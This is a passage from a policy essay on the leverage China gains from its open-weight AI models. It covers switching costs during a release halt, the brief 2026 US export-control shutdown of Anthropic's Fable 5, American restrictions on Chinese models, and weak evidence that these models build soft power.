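Users could also keep the last version while they decided what to do. How long it would remain good enough depends on the job. A bank that uses Qwen to sort letters into complaints and enquiries might keep using it for years, because the letters don't become much harder to sort. Many people were still downloading Llama 3.1 almost two years after its release. The weights keep working, and independent programmers maintain most of the software that runs them. The model won't know about recent events, but users can give it a search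 tool.

A team that uses an old AI model to find security holes might fall behind within months, even if the model worked exactly as before, because attackers would get newer models from elsewhere. A software company might also lose customers if its rivals had better coding agents.

A simple calculation shows the most a user should give up to keep receiving new releases. Suppose that an old model costs its user *a* more in lost benefits each month, so that the loss is *a* in the first month, 2*a* in the second and so on. The user could instead pay a switching cost *S* and move to a rival model that is worth *q* less per month than the withheld releases. For a halt of *T* months, the most the user should concede is the smaller of these two costs:

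largest concession = min(a × T(T + 1)/2, S + q × T)

Take a ministry with *a* = $2,000, *S* = $40,000 and *q* = $3,000. If the halt lasts three months, keeping the old model costs $12,000 and switching costs $49,000. The ministry should wait, and it should give up no more than $12,000 to avoid a threatened halt of that length. Over a year, keeping the old model would cost $156,000 and switching $76,000. If the ministry expects a halt of eight months or more, it should switch at once.

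Users can therefore limit the damage by running the old version during a short halt and switching to rival models during a long one. China's leverage would grow if switching became more expensive or if rival models fell further behind. On Raschka's December figures, the best American open model was about three months behind the best Chinese one. If all Chinese releases had stopped then, American open models might have caught up with Kimi K3.1 Pro in roughly that time, provided they kept improving as fast as the leading closed models.

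Three months is too short for Beijing to extract much from most users. But the gap might be longer if American developers had no Chinese releases to learn from, and the average doesn't reflect every user's needs. A country might rely on Qwen for a language that no American open model handles well. Its next-best choice could be much worse than the general scores suggest, which would give Beijing more leverage over that country.

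### The Fable 5 shutdown

The American government has already shown how quickly it can cut off access to a closed model. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a more capable model for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States too. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, presumably because it couldn't quickly check each user's nationality.

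The government worried that users could get around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with some hacking tasks, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said the government had not given it detailed written evidence. Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access began returning the next day. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, reports that Anthropic promised in return to find and fix security problems, tell the government about malicious use and help write standards for later models. Washington won these concessions from an American company, and nothing in these accounts suggests that it asked foreign users or their governments for anything.

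The shutdown still showed foreign customers what the American government could do to them. A company in Seoul that had built its product on Fable 5 lost access to the model overnight and had no copy to run. It could use another Anthropic model that stayed available, such as Opus 4.8, but it had to switch immediately. In the calculation above, it could not have kept the old version while it waited.

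If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, the order would have stopped only new downloads from Anthropic and use through Anthropic's own service. A company with its own copy could have kept using it, which would have protected the company from political pressure. But the government would have had no way to fix the safeguards on that copy, so the security problem would have been permanent.

A company could likewise lose access to a closed Chinese model it uses through an API if Beijing gave a similar order. Sharma argues that countries now have reason to doubt both the United States and China as suppliers, since Washington also introduced limits on the developing world's access to computing in January 2025 and dropped them by May.

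### What Washington has done about Chinese models

Most US restrictions on Chinese open models apply where the government is the customer. The December 2025 defence bill ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. Sharma finds that every restriction Congress has enacted on Chinese models works through government purchasing, and adds that a ban on downloads might not be lawful.

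American law gives officials few ways to control weights that are already public. A January 2025 rule would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but exempted published weights. The government cancelled the rule two days before it was due to take effect, according to Cheung and Wang. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work if the government applies them at the right chokepoints.

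By June 2026, a panel of US officials had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, which limits what American firms can sell to them. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. This suggests that American officials had to weigh possible Chinese retaliation, but China can retaliate in many ways, including through trade, and nothing indicates that Beijing threatened to withhold its models.

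The release of Kimi K3 the following month revived these proposals. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on Chinese model makers, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). The administration also reportedly considered adding Moonshot to the Entity List and making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

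Liability for hosting Chinese models could have a large effect without stopping any downloads. Most American companies can't run a model as big as Kimi K3 themselves, so they would lose access if hosts withdrew it. People running small Qwen models on their own computers would notice little. The US government would mostly be hurting American companies that had built products on the largest Chinese models.

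The companies that signed the July letter on open weights warned against broad restrictions. Many had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run Chinese models, and Microsoft rents out computing power. But Sharma also opposes relying on restrictions and thinks the United States should offer other countries good open models, along with affordable computing power and finance.

The new measures reported that autumn were about chips. In late November, the US government restricted sales to seven companies, including Alibaba's subsidiary Apex, because they might divert AI chips. Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* says the government will normally refuse licences for these sales. Other rules restrict remote access to advanced American chips, according to KSL's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*. These measures could slow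 the development of future Chinese models but don't stop anyone from using existing ones.

### Have attitudes or standards changed?

Good evidence that open models bring China soft power would show a change in what foreigners want, such as more favourable opinions of China, more votes with it in international organisations or more support for its technical standards. Sharma, Cheung and Wang, and Just Security all discuss the wider influence that models might bring, but none cites an opinion survey, vote or AI standards decision that shifted as adoption grew.

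The closest thing to a vote came in July 2026, when 29 countries signed on as founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body that promises to help developing countries with AI. Cheung and Wang see access to models as its main attraction, much as development loans were for the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China also founded.

Membership isn't good evidence, however, that open models caused political support. Countries that already had close ties with China were probably more likely to join, and any country could download Qwen without joining. The commerce ministry has promised easier export approval for technology that members need for joint AI projects, so membership would become more valuable if Beijing restricted releases and outsiders could no longer get the same models.

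A better test would compare countries before and after they adopted Chinese models. Let A₀ and A₁ be the average opinion of China in countries that adopted them heavily, before and after. B₀ and B₁ are the same averages for similar countries that adopted them little. Then

estimated effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

If favourable opinion rose from 40% to 46% in the first group and from 41% to 45% in the second, the estimated effect would be two percentage points. Researchers would still have to rule out other causes, such as new trade deals. They could use the same method to study votes at the United Nations, or whether American models affect opinions of the United States.

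Evidence from South Korea and the United States, both heavy users of Chinese models, doesn't suggest much soft power. South Korean developers took up Qwen quickly, but most companies in Choi's survey still distrusted Chinese AI services, and Naver Cloud lost its place in the national AI programme for using parts of Qwen. In the United States, Chinese models gained users while officials discussed sanctions. Opinions of China might have been worse without the free models, but neither case shows people growing fonder of China as they used more of its AI.

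Chinese scholars openly hope for influence over rules. Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei, whom Cheung and Wang quote, argue that countries receiving open models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and governance norms that come with them. Zhang and Xu call this "using technology to carry rules".

It isn't clear which rules a downloaded model spreads. Many Chinese developers release models under the Apache or MIT licence, which both come from the United States, and Moonshot tells its users to send requests in OpenAI's format. A Chinese model can therefore spread American conventions. Zhang and Xu's claim would have stronger support if chipmakers outside China began designing for DeepSeek's number format.

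Huawei had a more direct route to influence over standards. It became a leader in patents declared essential for building 5G equipment, and it gained enough standing to propose redesigning the internet's architecture at the International Telecommunication Union. Huawei can license its patents and negotiate over them. The Apache licence already gives users permission to use and modify a model, so the developer has much less to bargain with.

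Openness seems to help Chinese companies overcome distrust. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said the company had to publish its weights to enter the American market because otherwise "people just don't accept your API". Li also said a company could become famous through open releases and then earn money from its API. This benefits Zhipu, but customers who will use a Chinese model only if they hold the weights are still being cautious about China.
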